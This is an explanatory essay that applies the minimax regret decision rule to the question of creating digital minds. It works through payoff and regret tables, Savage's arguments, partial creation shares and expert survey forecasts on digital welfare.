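# Minimax regret and the choice to create digital minds

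## What does minimax regret tell a person to do?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when the chooser has no probabilities. For each option, the chooser finds the most its result could fall short of the best available result, then picks the option for which this largest shortfall is smallest. Statisticians developed the rule around 1950, and economists now use it mostly for policy and medical treatment. The rule can also be used to decide whether people should create digital minds, and the answer depends on what counts as a shortfall.

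Here, a digital mind is an AI system or other computer-based system whose own experiences or interests matter morally. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, uses the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience, and most of its participants thought such systems possible in principle. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) instead defines digital minds by traits anyone can observe, such as agency, personality and intelligence, which make a system a natural candidate for moral consideration. The sense used here is closest to that of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Their *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to reason and decide for themselves, and suggests that such machines could matter in their own right.

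It is very hard to determine whether any present or future system qualifies. The forum post *Open strategic questions for digital minds* expresses doubt that anyone will settle this soon, so it prioritizes the question of what is robustly good to do under deep uncertainty. Minimax regret is at least a candidate answer because it doesn't require probabilities.

### Options, states and payoffs

Decision theorists describe a choice with a menu of options, a list of states (ways the world might turn out to be, which the chooser does not control) and a payoff for each option in each state. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, gives a small example in dollars:

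| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Option B | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Option C | 4 | 18 | 7 |

A chooser can drop an option if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Nearly everybody accepts that step, but it rules out nothing in this table, because A is best in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that no way of choosing among the remaining options is optimal, and that the most anyone can offer is a reasonable one. They set out three. Let $C$ be the menu, $S$ the set of states and $w(c,s)$ the payoff of option $c$ in state $s$.

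The first rule is to maximise expected value. The chooser gives each state a probability $\pi(s)$ and takes the option with the highest average payoff:

$$\max_{c\in C}\ \sum_{s\in S}\pi(s)\,w(c,s)$$

If the three states are equally likely, A averages about 7.3, B about 10.7 and C about 9.7, so the chooser takes B.

Maximin drops the probabilities and looks only at the worst payoff of each option:

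$$\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{s\in S}\ w(c,s)$$

The worst payoffs are 2 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. Maximin therefore picks C.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but it compares each payoff with what the chooser could have had in the same state:

$$\min_{c\in C}\ \max_{s\in S}\ \Big[\max_{d\in C}w(d,s)-w(c,s)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the regret of option $c$ in state $s$. In state 2, for instance, the best available payoff is 30 and A's payoff is 10, so A's regret is 20. Across the three states, A's regrets are 0, 20 and 5, B's are 9, 0 and 6, and C's are 6, 12 and 0. The largest regret is 20 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C, and the chooser takes B because 9 is the smallest of these.

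Expected value and minimax regret both favor B when the three states are equally likely, but they can differ under other odds. If state 1 has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, A has the highest expected value (9.2), while the minimax regret choice is still B because its formula doesn't use the probabilities $\pi$.

### Whether a new happy life adds to the payoff

Filling in such a table for digital minds requires first deciding whether the existence of a happy being makes an outcome better. According to totalism it does, because an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* illustrates this with the choice to have a child. On this view, having a happy child is good in itself, apart from any joy it brings to others, and it is better the further the child's life is above a "neutral life", one neither good nor bad for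 the person living it.

On a person-affecting view, welfare matters only as it affects particular beings, so failing to create a happy being is no loss. *How important is population ethics* (2014), a blog post, names Melinda Roberts and Jan Narveson among the defenders of such views, on which people can improve the world by making others happy but not by creating happy people. Many who agree with them still think that adding an utterly miserable life makes the world worse, and this asymmetry raises further problems.

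The dispute is about merely possible beings, which would exist only if somebody took a certain option. The happy minds that a developer decides not to create are one example.

Shulman and Bostrom's answer on creating digital minds also depends on whether adding happy people is good. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, they think the answer is probably yes on views that hold it is. On views that deny this, it depends on whether the new minds would benefit people who already exist and on how good or bad the new lives would be. Uncertainty makes the question harder. *Population Ethics under Risk* illustrates this with the cost of childcare, which affects how many children people have. If the chance that a possible child never exists counts heavily against a policy, that is a reason to oppose making childcare more expensive, but the objection is weaker if that chance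 has neutral value.

### A hundred digital minds

Nobody seems to have published an application of minimax regret to the creation of digital minds, so the numbers that follow are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer can create 100 digital minds or abstain. In one state the minds would flourish, and each would have a welfare of +1, where 0 is the neutral life. In the other they would suffer, at −0.4 each. Creating them costs nothing and affects nobody else. A totalist adds up the welfare:

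| Payoff | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 100 | −40 | −40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who follows maximin abstains, since abstaining has a payoff of 0 and the worst payoff from creating is −40. A developer who maximizes expected value creates the minds if the probability $p$ that they would flourish is more than 2/7, about 29 percent. Above that threshold, the average payoff from creating, $100p-40(1-p)$ or $140p-40$, is greater than zero.

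Under minimax regret, an option's regret in each column is the best payoff in that column minus the option's own payoff. If the minds would flourish, the best payoff is 100, so creating has no regret and abstaining has a regret of 100. If they would suffer, the best payoff is 0, and creating has a regret of 40.

| Regret | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
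| Create | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Abstain | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The largest regret of creating is 40 and that of abstaining is 100, so minimax regret favors creating. Maximin favors abstaining on the same payoffs, and the difference comes entirely from the 100 in the bottom row. A totalist includes that regret because a hundred good lives that never happen are a shortfall like any other. Someone with a person-affecting view would want to remove it.

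Two complications deserve a mention, because each can change the answer without touching the payoffs.

The first is randomising. The statisticians who devised the rule let the chooser pick between options by tossing a coin, which could be weighted. If the developer creates the minds with probability $q$, the average regret is $100(1-q)$ when the minds would flourish and $40q$ when they would suffer. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q=5/7$, where both are about 28.6. So under the rule, a developer who can randomise should create the minds with probability $5/7$. Few people would want to settle such a question by lottery, and the verdict "create" applies when the only options are to create the minds or not.

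The other complication is that regret in the formula is the result of a subtraction, not a feeling. Bonanno argues that people choose so as to protect themselves from regret they expect to feel, and that they can feel it only if they learn another option would have done better. He revises the rule accordingly. Applied to the hundred minds, a case Bonanno does not discuss, his version reverses the result and favors abstaining. A developer who abstains never finds out whether the minds would have flourished, so abstaining has a regret of 0. A developer who creates them and sees them suffer has a regret of 40. If the developer could not tell a suffering digital mind from a flourishing one, which is plausible, neither option would carry any regret and the rule would not favor either.

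That seems a good reason to keep using the quantity if the question is ethical, since a hundred lives are no less valuable when nobody will learn how they would have gone.

### Savage on loss and negative income

The usual complaint that such rules are absurdly pessimistic, because only the worst case counts, fits maximin better than minimax regret, and the history of the rule explains why. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, studied maximin in a 1950 book. The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951, criticised this pessimism, and proposed the version based on shortfalls, minimax regret.

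Savage called a payoff "income" and the shortfall from the best available income "loss". Some people preferred the word "regret", but he thought it too charged with emotion. Maximin minimises the largest negative of income, while minimax regret minimises the largest loss. The two rules coincide when the best available income in every state is zero. Savage believed Wald mostly had such cases in mind, which made the difference easy to miss. For the hundred minds, the best available income is zero if they would suffer and 100 if they would flourish, so the rules differ.

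Savage replied that the charge of ultrapessimism applies to minimax on negative income, which is maximin, but not to minimax on loss, which is minimax regret. In his example, a ladder may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one is worth −1 in either state. Using it is worth +1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because the owner gets hurt. Under both rules, an owner who knows nothing more throws the ladder away. Suppose, though, that a free test gives the wrong answer one time in ten. An owner who follows the test can expect −1.9 if the ladder is defective and +0.8 if it is sound. Because −1.9 is worse than the certain −1 of throwing the ladder away, the maximin owner ignores the test, and would ignore any imperfect test. The minimax regret owner uses it, because the regrets of following it are 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, while throwing the ladder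 away regardless has a largest regret of 2.

Maximin has the same defect in the case of the hundred minds. If the evidence leaves any chance that the developer will create minds that suffer, the worst expected payoff is below zero, and the developer abstains no matter how encouraging the evidence is.

A second case, which Savage took from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, concerns a coin of unknown bias. Someone sees it tossed $n$ times, names a probability of heads for the next toss, and then pays a fine equal to the square of the error. The minimax policy for negative income is to name one half whatever the tosses showed, because that fixes the expected fine at exactly 1/4. The minimax policy for loss uses the tosses and keeps the expected loss at $1/\big(4(1+\sqrt{n})^2\big)$, which is about 0.002 after a hundred tosses. The loss from always naming one half can be as high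 as 0.25.

Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, revisits the argument from Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* in response to Giovanni Parmigiani, who showed in 1992 that a follower of minimax regret, like a follower of maximin, would never pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler replies that the parallel is weaker than it looks. In some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin chooser, but it is always possible to devise one for which a minimax regret chooser would pay. A chooser who uses ordinary probabilities, the main rival to minimax regret, would also never pay for some relevant experiments, so of the three approaches only maximin can lead someone to ignore all evidence.

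Bonanno's paper also covers a chooser who is only partly pessimistic and scores each option by a weighted mix of its largest and smallest regret. When every option is best in some state, every smallest regret is zero, so the mix scales down the largest regrets without changing their order. This is true in the case of the hundred minds, so the rule favors creating them for any positive weight on the largest regret.

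### Why the rule still has defenders

Savage did not think anyone could defend minimax regret in every case. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person would toss a fair coin to choose a side, though any sensible person in 1954 would have bet against obsolescence. He called the rule, at best, a rule of thumb, and found it acceptable mainly when the largest loss it allows is quite small compared with what other serious options put at risk. The case of the hundred minds does not meet that condition very well, since the rule allows a loss of up to 40 and the alternative risks 100.

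Savage was more favorable to minimax regret as a way for a group to compromise. Members of a committee may hold different probabilities and still have to act together. Each member can work out how much worse the committee's choice looks, given her own probabilities, than the option she thinks best, and the committee can then choose so that the largest of these complaints is as small as possible. If an optimist is certain that the hundred minds would flourish and a pessimist is certain that they would suffer, the regret table becomes a table of their complaints. The optimist's complaint against abstaining is 100 and the pessimist's complaint against creating is 40, so, lotteries aside, the committee creates the minds. Savage also saw drawbacks. The rule ignores how many members hold each view, so ninety-nine pessimists and one optimist would reach the same decision, and members have a motive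 to lie about what they believe.

The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes minimax as the most used approach in the theoretical economics of policy choice since a 2004 article by the economist Charles Manski, usually with regret as the measure of loss. The review concedes that regret has no obvious concrete meaning, but suggests interpreting it as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. For the developer who abstains, that would be 100, though it is unclear who would receive it.

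Dominitz and Manski make a current case for minimax regret. They write mainly about missing data, and they doubt that the present kind of AI system will handle it better than people do. In one of their examples, a 2024 election poll, 54.4 percent of respondents backed Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people approached had responded. With no assumption about the nonrespondents, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. A pollster can get a single figure by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents, or by putting a probability distribution over how they differ. Dominitz and Manski object that there is often little credible basis for either, and Manski calls the result "incredible certitude". Minimax regret appeals to them because an option's maximum regret measures how far it can fall short of the best choice, whichever state is the true one.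 They also cite work by Manski and others that uses the rule to combine rival climate models, which can be checked against only one climate history.

Digital minds seem to fit this reasoning well. There is no record of earlier digital minds whose welfare anyone could check, and nobody can observe the welfare that uncreated minds would have had. But this is an argument for deciding without probabilities, which both maximin and minimax regret do. Dominitz and Manski do not rank either rule above the other, or above expected value. A developer who accepts everything they say about missing information could still follow maximin and not create the hundred minds.

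## When does the rule favour creating digital minds if lost flourishing counts?

Minimax regret favours creating the hundred minds because 100 is larger than 40. The same comparison works for any other pair of numbers. Let $V > 0$ be the minds' total welfare in the state where they would flourish, and $-S < 0$ their total welfare in the state where they would suffer. Abstaining has a payoff of 0 in either state.

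### The gain against the loss

| Regret | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | $S$ | $S$ |
| Abstain | $V$ | 0 | $V$ |

Under the rule, the developer creates the minds if $V>S$ and abstains if $S>V$. If the two are equal, the rule allows either choice. A developer who did not count lost flourishing would write 0 in place of the $V$ in the bottom row. Abstaining would then have no regret in any state, and no amount of possible happiness could make the rule favour creation.

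The condition is an instance of something that holds whenever the menu has two options, however many states there are. In any state, an option either does at least as well as the other, so that its regret is zero, or loses by some margin, and that margin is its regret. Its largest regret is therefore the widest margin by which the other option ever beats it. For options $c$ and $d$:

$$\text{largest regret of } c=\max_{s\in S^*}\ \max\{0,\ w(d,s)-w(c,s)\}$$

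Here $S^*$ is the set of states, starred to distinguish it from the loss $S$. With two options, minimising the largest regret means choosing the option with the larger maximum advantage over the other. Creating beats abstaining by at most $V$, and abstaining beats creating by at most $S$, so the rule favours creating when $V > S$.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, states the same condition for a planner who must give everyone treatment A or everyone treatment B, and who knows only a lower and an upper bound on the average result of each. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses A if B's best case minus A's worst case is smaller than A's best case minus B's worst case. If A is abstaining, with both bounds at 0, and B is creating, with bounds of $-S$ and $V$, the planner abstains when $V<S$. A maximin planner compares only the two lower bounds,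 and so abstains for any positive $S$, however large $V$ is.

States in which both options have the same value don't affect the rule's verdict, because neither option has any regret in them. For example, the hundred systems might have no experiences or interests, in which case they are not digital minds and both options have a value of 0. The rule therefore gives the same verdict to a developer who is 95 percent sure that no computer could ever be conscious and to one who is sure that computers can be, as long as neither rules out flourishing or suffering altogether.

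That stops being harmless once creating the minds has a cost. Suppose it costs existing people an amount $k$ of welfare in every state. Creating now wins by at most $V-k$ and abstaining by at most $S+k$, so the rule favors creating only if $V-S>2k$. The cost counts twice because it narrows one margin and widens the other. For the hundred minds, the verdict flips when the cost passes 30, since both margins are then 70. Below 30, the rule tells the developer to pay, and it would do so even if the systems were almost certainly empty and the money almost certainly wasted. (A benefit to existing people, such as useful work, also counts twice, in the other direction.)

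### Acting as if the odds were even

Somebody who maximizes expected value needs the probability $p$ that the minds would flourish. Creating them has an average payoff of $pV-(1-p)S$, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{S}{V+S}$$

For the hundred minds, this threshold is again 0.29. If flourishing and suffering are equally likely, the inequality reduces to $V>S$, which is the minimax regret condition. So with these two options and two states, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value at even odds.

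Expected value and minimax regret can disagree when the odds are not even. If the chance of flourishing is only 20 percent, creating the hundred minds has an expected payoff of $20-32=-12$, so expected value favours abstaining, while minimax regret still favours creating. If the minds could instead gain 40 or lose 100, a developer who is 80 percent confident that they would flourish expects a payoff of $32-20=+12$ from creating them. Expected value then favours creating, while minimax regret favours abstaining.

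An obvious complaint is that the rule implicitly reintroduces probabilities and sets them at 50 percent for no reason. The complaint has some force. A defender can answer that using the rule doesn't commit anyone to a view about the odds, and that it matches a 50 percent probability only because the table is so small. With more states, the rule works as if the odds were split evenly between the two states with the widest margins and the rest had no chance of occurring, which hardly anyone would believe. But this answer makes the rule look odder rather than better, and it raises the question of which states belong in the table.

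The complaint also has a practical side. Savage's ladder showed that a follower of minimax regret will use a test whose error rate is known. But an expert's opinion that flourishing is the more likely state has no known error rate, and the formula has no place for it unless the opinion rules out one of the states. Much of what people have written about the welfare of digital minds is evidence of this kind.

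### Creating only some of them

So far the developer has had to create all hundred minds or none. In practice somebody who can make a hundred can usually make sixty. Let the developer create any share $x$ of the minds, and suppose that the total welfare, good or bad, is proportional to the share. If the minds would flourish, the best choice is to create all of them, and a developer who creates the share $x$ falls short by $(1-x)V$. If they would suffer, the best choice is to create none, and the regret is $xS$. The first quantity falls as $x$ rises and the second one grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

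$$(1-x)V=xS\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{V}{V+S}$$

At that point the regret in both states is $VS/(V+S)$, less than either $V$ or $S$. For the hundred minds, the share is 100/140, or 71 percent, and the worst regret falls from 40 to 28.6. The exact optimum is about 71.4 minds, and the best whole number is 72.

| Minds created | Regret if they would flourish | Regret if they would suffer | Largest regret |
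|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 72 | 28 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The figures 71 percent and 28.6 also came up when the developer could choose by lottery, and the algebra is the same. With the lottery, though, 28.6 is only an average, because the developer ends up with either a hundred minds or none and can still fall 100 short. A developer who creates 71 percent of the minds falls short by no more than about 28.6, whichever state is true. This option also comes nearer to meeting Savage's requirement that the largest loss the rule allows be small compared with the losses the other options risk.

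The formula comes from work on medical and school policy. Manski (2009), *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, derives it for a planner who knows how well the existing treatment works but knows only lower and upper bounds for the new one. The share that gets the new treatment is its best case minus the known result, divided by the difference between its best and worst cases. In the paper's school example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the 4 grades of high school, and a new preparatory program could leave them anywhere from 0 to 4. The planner enrolls $(4-2.7)/4$ of the pupils, or 32.5 percent. With abstaining as the existing treatment and a known result of 0, the same formula gives $V/(V+S)$.

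Manski illustrates his case for splitting with an invented disease, x-pox. Everyone in a community has it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. Only one of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everybody the same treatment, in which case the whole community lives or dies, or it can give each treatment to half the community, in which case exactly half will live. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either choice.

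Once the developer can create a share of the minds, the condition $V>S$ determines only whether that share is more than half, not whether to create any. If the possible suffering were ten times the possible flourishing, the rule would still create one mind in eleven. It would create none only if $V$ were zero, and all of them only if $S$ were zero. Under expected value, the average payoff is the share $x$ times a fixed number, so the best choice is to create all the minds if that number is positive and none if it is negative. Manski makes the same point about a planner with subjective probabilities, for whom splitting generally makes sense only if value is not proportional to the share.

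Hedging here means creating some minds that, for all the developer knows, will suffer, in order to limit how much happiness is lost. Some people will find the hedge reassuring, but creating fewer minds will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a duty not to take that risk. Manski (2008) allows for this in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, where he says that the minimax regret choice is always a split when the better policy is unclear, "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations", that is, considerations of duty apart from results.

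Creating digital minds could well involve a large fixed amount of suffering. A company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies, so any suffering in training happens whether it runs one copy or a hundred. In the 2025 survey, experts' median estimate of the share of digital minds' welfare that would come before deployment was 10 percent. Suppose that a tenth of the suffering in the example, 4 units out of 40, falls in training. The rule then creates 70.6 percent of the minds instead of 71.4 percent. If half the suffering fell in training, the share would drop only to two-thirds, so the rule would still create some of the minds but not all.

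The assumption that welfare is proportional to the number of minds is less secure. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively support it in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, where they propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, other things equal. Someone who thinks a second identical copy adds little or nothing would have to count distinct minds instead of copies.

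The number of minds may also change after the developer sets it. Manski warns that splitting does not work when what happens to one unit affects the others, as with carbon emissions, where a ton emitted anywhere warms the whole planet. Digital minds might copy themselves, or other people might copy them, so a developer who settles on 72 minds but cannot control copying has not really chosen a share.

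### How much flourishing could go missing

People who want to create digital minds usually start from how large $V$ could be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom use the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and list nine ways a digital mind could be one. Several of these don't depend on an unusual theory of welfare. Software is easy to copy, so the number of digital minds could grow quickly. Each would probably need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine ten digital minds running for a year on the energy that supports one human for a month. Computer chips also switch millions of times more often than neurons fire, so a mind with human-like abilities might think thousands of times faster than a person and experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

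Other routes depend on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, engineers could leave out the boredom and habituation that wear human pleasures down. If it is getting what one wants, they could build minds whose wants are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that a certain red button be pressed at least once. If it includes things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have far more of these than people can. Shulman and Bostrom think that at least one of the routes will probably work, whichever theory of welfare is right, and that on many views which value new good lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an "existential catastrophe", a drastic loss of the future's value. (Bostrom has made a related argument about the cost of delay.)

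*The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, a forum post from 2022, reaches a similar view from the opposite worry, that people will fill the future with systems that only seem conscious. It argues that most of the future's potential welfare plausibly belongs to digital minds, so failing to give them consciousness "could be a huge opportunity lost", perhaps as bad as human extinction. A developer who builds a hundred non-conscious systems when a hundred flourishing ones were possible has a regret of 100, the same as one who builds nothing.

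The rule's recommendation, however, depends on the size of $V$ relative to $S$, and most ways to enlarge one also enlarge the other. If the hundred minds run a thousand times faster for the same calendar time, $V$ becomes 100,000 and $S$ becomes 40,000. The developer should still create them, or 71 percent of them if a share is allowed, and the break-even probability for expected value is still 0.29. Only the amounts of regret change, with the worst regret of creating them all rising from 40 to 40,000. Making more copies has the same effect. Bostrom and Shulman list the number of copies, the speed of computation and the strength of feeling as ways in which experience, painful as well as pleasant, can vary in amount or quality.

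An argument for a large $V$ therefore helps the case for creation only if it raises $V$ relative to $S$. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have given animals stronger pains than pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating has nearly as much at stake per second. Engineers are under no such pressure and could design pleasures as intense as the worst torments. That would bring the best moments up to the level of the worst ones but not past it, and Shulman and Bostrom allow in the same paragraph for misery beyond anything in human experience. For a digital mind copied closely from a human brain, the argument weakens the case for creation, since such a mind would presumably inherit the imbalance. If its best possible life is less good than its worst possible life is bad, $S$ exceeds $V$, and a developer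 who must create all or none should abstain.

That inference is shaky, because a scale of momentary feelings does not settle how good or bad whole lives can be. People rarely stay in extreme pain for years. Still, it shows that a supporter of creation would have to focus on how bad the lives could be. A design that left out the capacity for prolonged agony would lower $S$ without changing $V$, and would help the case for creation more than any number of extra copies.

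### Suffering on the same scale

The case for a large $S$ can rest on the same premises. If digital minds are cheap to make, there could be enormous numbers of miserable ones. If they run fast, a single year could contain thousands of years of suffering. And if the range of possible minds is as wide as the optimists say, some may be able to suffer in ways worse than anything an animal can feel. One need not be a totalist, or any kind of utilitarian, to think this would be terrible.

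Some mechanisms would apply to suffering in particular. Shulman and Bostrom describe a market in which producers keep making minds until wages cover only the cost of the hardware, and delete old versions as soon as better ones are available. Many minds would then have very short lives, though they could live much longer. If death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts a good life short, each deletion adds to the loss. Bostrom and Shulman add that firms and states may lack the sympathies that usually restrain parents, and that somebody could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind inside a computer without anyone else seeing. They want society to avoid anything like factory farming for digital minds.

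A developer who noticed that the minds were suffering could stop running them, which would limit $S$. The figure of 40 in the example is for a case where nobody does. But suffering is hard to detect. A system trained on human writing can describe pain it does not feel, and might be trained not to mention pain it does feel, so its words and behavior cannot establish whether it is suffering. A developer who cannot tell whether the minds are suffering cannot limit $S$ in this way.

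The comments on the 2022 forum post include an argument that $S$ is small. A commenter objected that treating empty systems as conscious would be tragic, but less so than causing astronomical suffering in systems that nobody recognizes as mattering because they do not act like humans or animals. The post's author replied that suffering is a specialized state that natural selection produced to deal with the particular limits of animal minds, and that engineers are unlikely to create it by accident. The author expected the main exception to be detailed simulations of biological minds and doubted that anyone would run many of them, but was wary of saying which of the two worries was greater.

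Even if that reply is right, it mostly affects how likely suffering is. It would not lower $S$ unless it showed that accidental suffering must also be mild. The same goes for the other side's claim that companies will want their digital minds to be content. Arguments about what developers will probably do can change $p$, but minimax regret does not use $p$. To change the verdict, an argument has to show that the best or worst case is bigger or smaller than people thought, or that one of them cannot happen.

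Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating a mind if its life will probably be wretched, whether or not the mind would be glad to exist. Following this advice requires judging what is likely, so a developer who has no probabilities cannot tell whether it applies to the hundred minds. If the developer can tell, they have information that minimax regret leaves out.

### What the forecasts settle

*Futures with Digital Minds* reports forecasts of both the scale and the sign of digital welfare, from a survey that Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad ran in February and March 2025. The 67 participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and professional networks,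 and they warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

Caviola and Saad asked participants how long it would take, after the first digital mind was created, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity means how much a being could be benefited or harmed. For these questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to leave out minds with much less welfare capacity than a typical human.

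| Digital minds match the welfare capacity of | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The medians are startling, and the gap between medians and means shows that a few participants expected growth to be very slow. Few expected super-beneficiaries to drive the growth. Participants were asked what share of digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5 percent, and the most common was zero. Some participants doubted that welfare grows in step with computing power, and others doubted that "a thousand times a human's capacity" means anything. For most participants, then, a very large $V$ would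 come from the number of digital minds.

Participants also rated whether the collective welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative on balance ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 67 participants, 52 answered. Their median was 5 and their mean 4.4, and 20 percent expected a negative balance. Hopeful participants mentioned deliberate design for happiness, training that links success with good experiences, and the ability of digital minds to modify themselves. The others mentioned mistreatment by people who do not believe the minds can feel, a lack of legal protection, dull work, and training that might itself be painful.

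Shiller separately estimates how many digital minds might exist, counting systems by their observable traits. One method adds up possible uses, from virtual friends to robot workers, and gives a median of about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 560 million in 2040, with the upper end of the range at 2.3 billion and 42.5 billion. The other starts from the growth of computing power and assumes that 0.01 percent of that power goes to digital minds, which gives 44 million in 2030 and 1.7 billion in 2040. Shiller deliberately keeps these numbers separate from estimates of welfare, since a system could have all these traits without having any experiences.

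In both sets of figures for scale, $V$ and $S$ grow by the same factor. Creating a billion minds instead of a hundred would make the choice much more important, but the rule would give the same answer.

Answers to the question about the balance of welfare don't settle what the rule recommends, because the question asked for the balance "in expectation", which combines how likely the good and bad outcomes are with how large they are. Minimax regret ignores the likelihoods. In the earlier pair of cases, the developer who is 80 percent sure of gaining 40 and otherwise loses 100 expects a positive balance, and would answer 5 or more, yet minimax regret favours abstaining. The developer with a 20 percent chance of gaining 100 and an 80 percent chance of losing 40 expects a negative balance, yet the rule favours creating the minds. Even if all 52 participants had answered "positive", the rule could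 still favour either choice. The question also covered every digital mind in the world, whoever made it and for whatever reason, and a careful developer's hundred minds might do much better than the average.

The survey does support keeping both columns in the table, the state where the minds would flourish and the one where they would suffer, since a fifth of the participants expected a negative balance and the median participant expected a mildly positive one. With both states included, counting lost flourishing gives abstaining a regret of $V$, so the rule can favour creation but does not always do so. A totalist who has to decide about all the minds at once also needs a reason to think that the best case is further above zero than the worst case is below it. Knowing how to design minds that cannot suffer much would give such a reason, but no one does. Participants' estimates of the best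 and worst cases on a common scale could have helped, but the survey did not collect them.

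## Which possible futures decide the verdict?

The table for the hundred minds has two states, which were enough to show how the rule works, but others are possible. The minds might run 500 times faster than the developer planned and have 500 times as much experience in the same year. Creating them would then have a payoff of −20,000 instead of −40 if they suffer, and 50,000 instead of 100 if they flourish. Or the systems might not be conscious at all, and existing people would lose 15 units of welfare for no benefit. Abstaining has a payoff of 0 in every state.

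| States on the list | Largest regret of creating | Largest regret of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and −40 (the original two) | 40 | 100 | Create |
| The original two and −15 | 40 | 100 | Create |
| The original two and −20,000 | 20,000 | 100 | Abstain |
| The original two, −20,000 and 50,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | Create |

With two options, only the best and worst cases for creating can affect the verdict. The developer could add a thousand states with payoffs between −40 and 100 without changing the choice, but a single state outside that range, however implausible, can reverse it. If the list includes a gain of 50,000, an opponent can change the verdict to not creating just by describing a possible loss of 60,000.

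Here the same assumption about speed produces both extreme states, so leaving out the good one would be an obvious mistake. Other extremes have no such counterpart. If someone stole the minds, copied them many times and mistreated the copies, the loss could be enormous, but there is no equally natural story in which a thief makes the copies enormously happy.

Some extreme states carry little weight under minimax regret. Suppose another company will fill its data centres with miserable minds whatever this developer does. Both options then have terrible payoffs, but neither option's regret is larger than the difference between those payoffs. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count this in favour of minimax regret. A maximin chooser would decide by that disaster alone, even if the options barely differed in it.

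### If nobody is there

The state with the −15 does not change the verdict because 15 is less than 40. The waste in the state without consciousness would have to exceed 100 to decide the verdict alone.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, explains why this state is so hard to assign a probability. Theories of consciousness differ on what to look for, and on whether a feature found in an animal would mean the same thing in a machine. People also disagree about how uncertain they should be. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, while others think the question is open. Minimax regret avoids that dispute because the developer only has to agree that each state belongs on the list.

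McClelland proposes asking instead whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, which he thinks ordinary research can make progress on. His proposal suits minimax regret well, though he does not discuss the rule. If researchers could show that the hundred systems have no such states, a developer who shares McClelland's assumption that only beings with good or bad experiences matter could rule out the futures in which they flourish or suffer. Only the −15 would be left, and the rule would favour abstaining. But he also says such a finding would be hard to establish, partly because a model may only be playing a role.

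### Payoffs with no ceiling

So far the developer could make at most a hundred minds. If there were no limit and each flourishing mind still added 1, there would be no best available payoff, because creating more minds would always be better. The shortfall would be infinite whether the developer created nobody or a trillion minds. Every option would tie, so the rule could not choose between them. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) excludes such cases by requiring an upper bound on the payoffs in every menu.

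Totalism supplies no such bound. Physical limits do, because there are only so many chips and so much energy, so the advice depends on a guess about those limits. If the developer can create up to $N$ minds, and each would have a welfare of +1 or −0.4 as before, the developer following the rule creates about 71 percent of $N$. That is about 714,000 minds if the limit is a million, and about 714 million if it is a billion.

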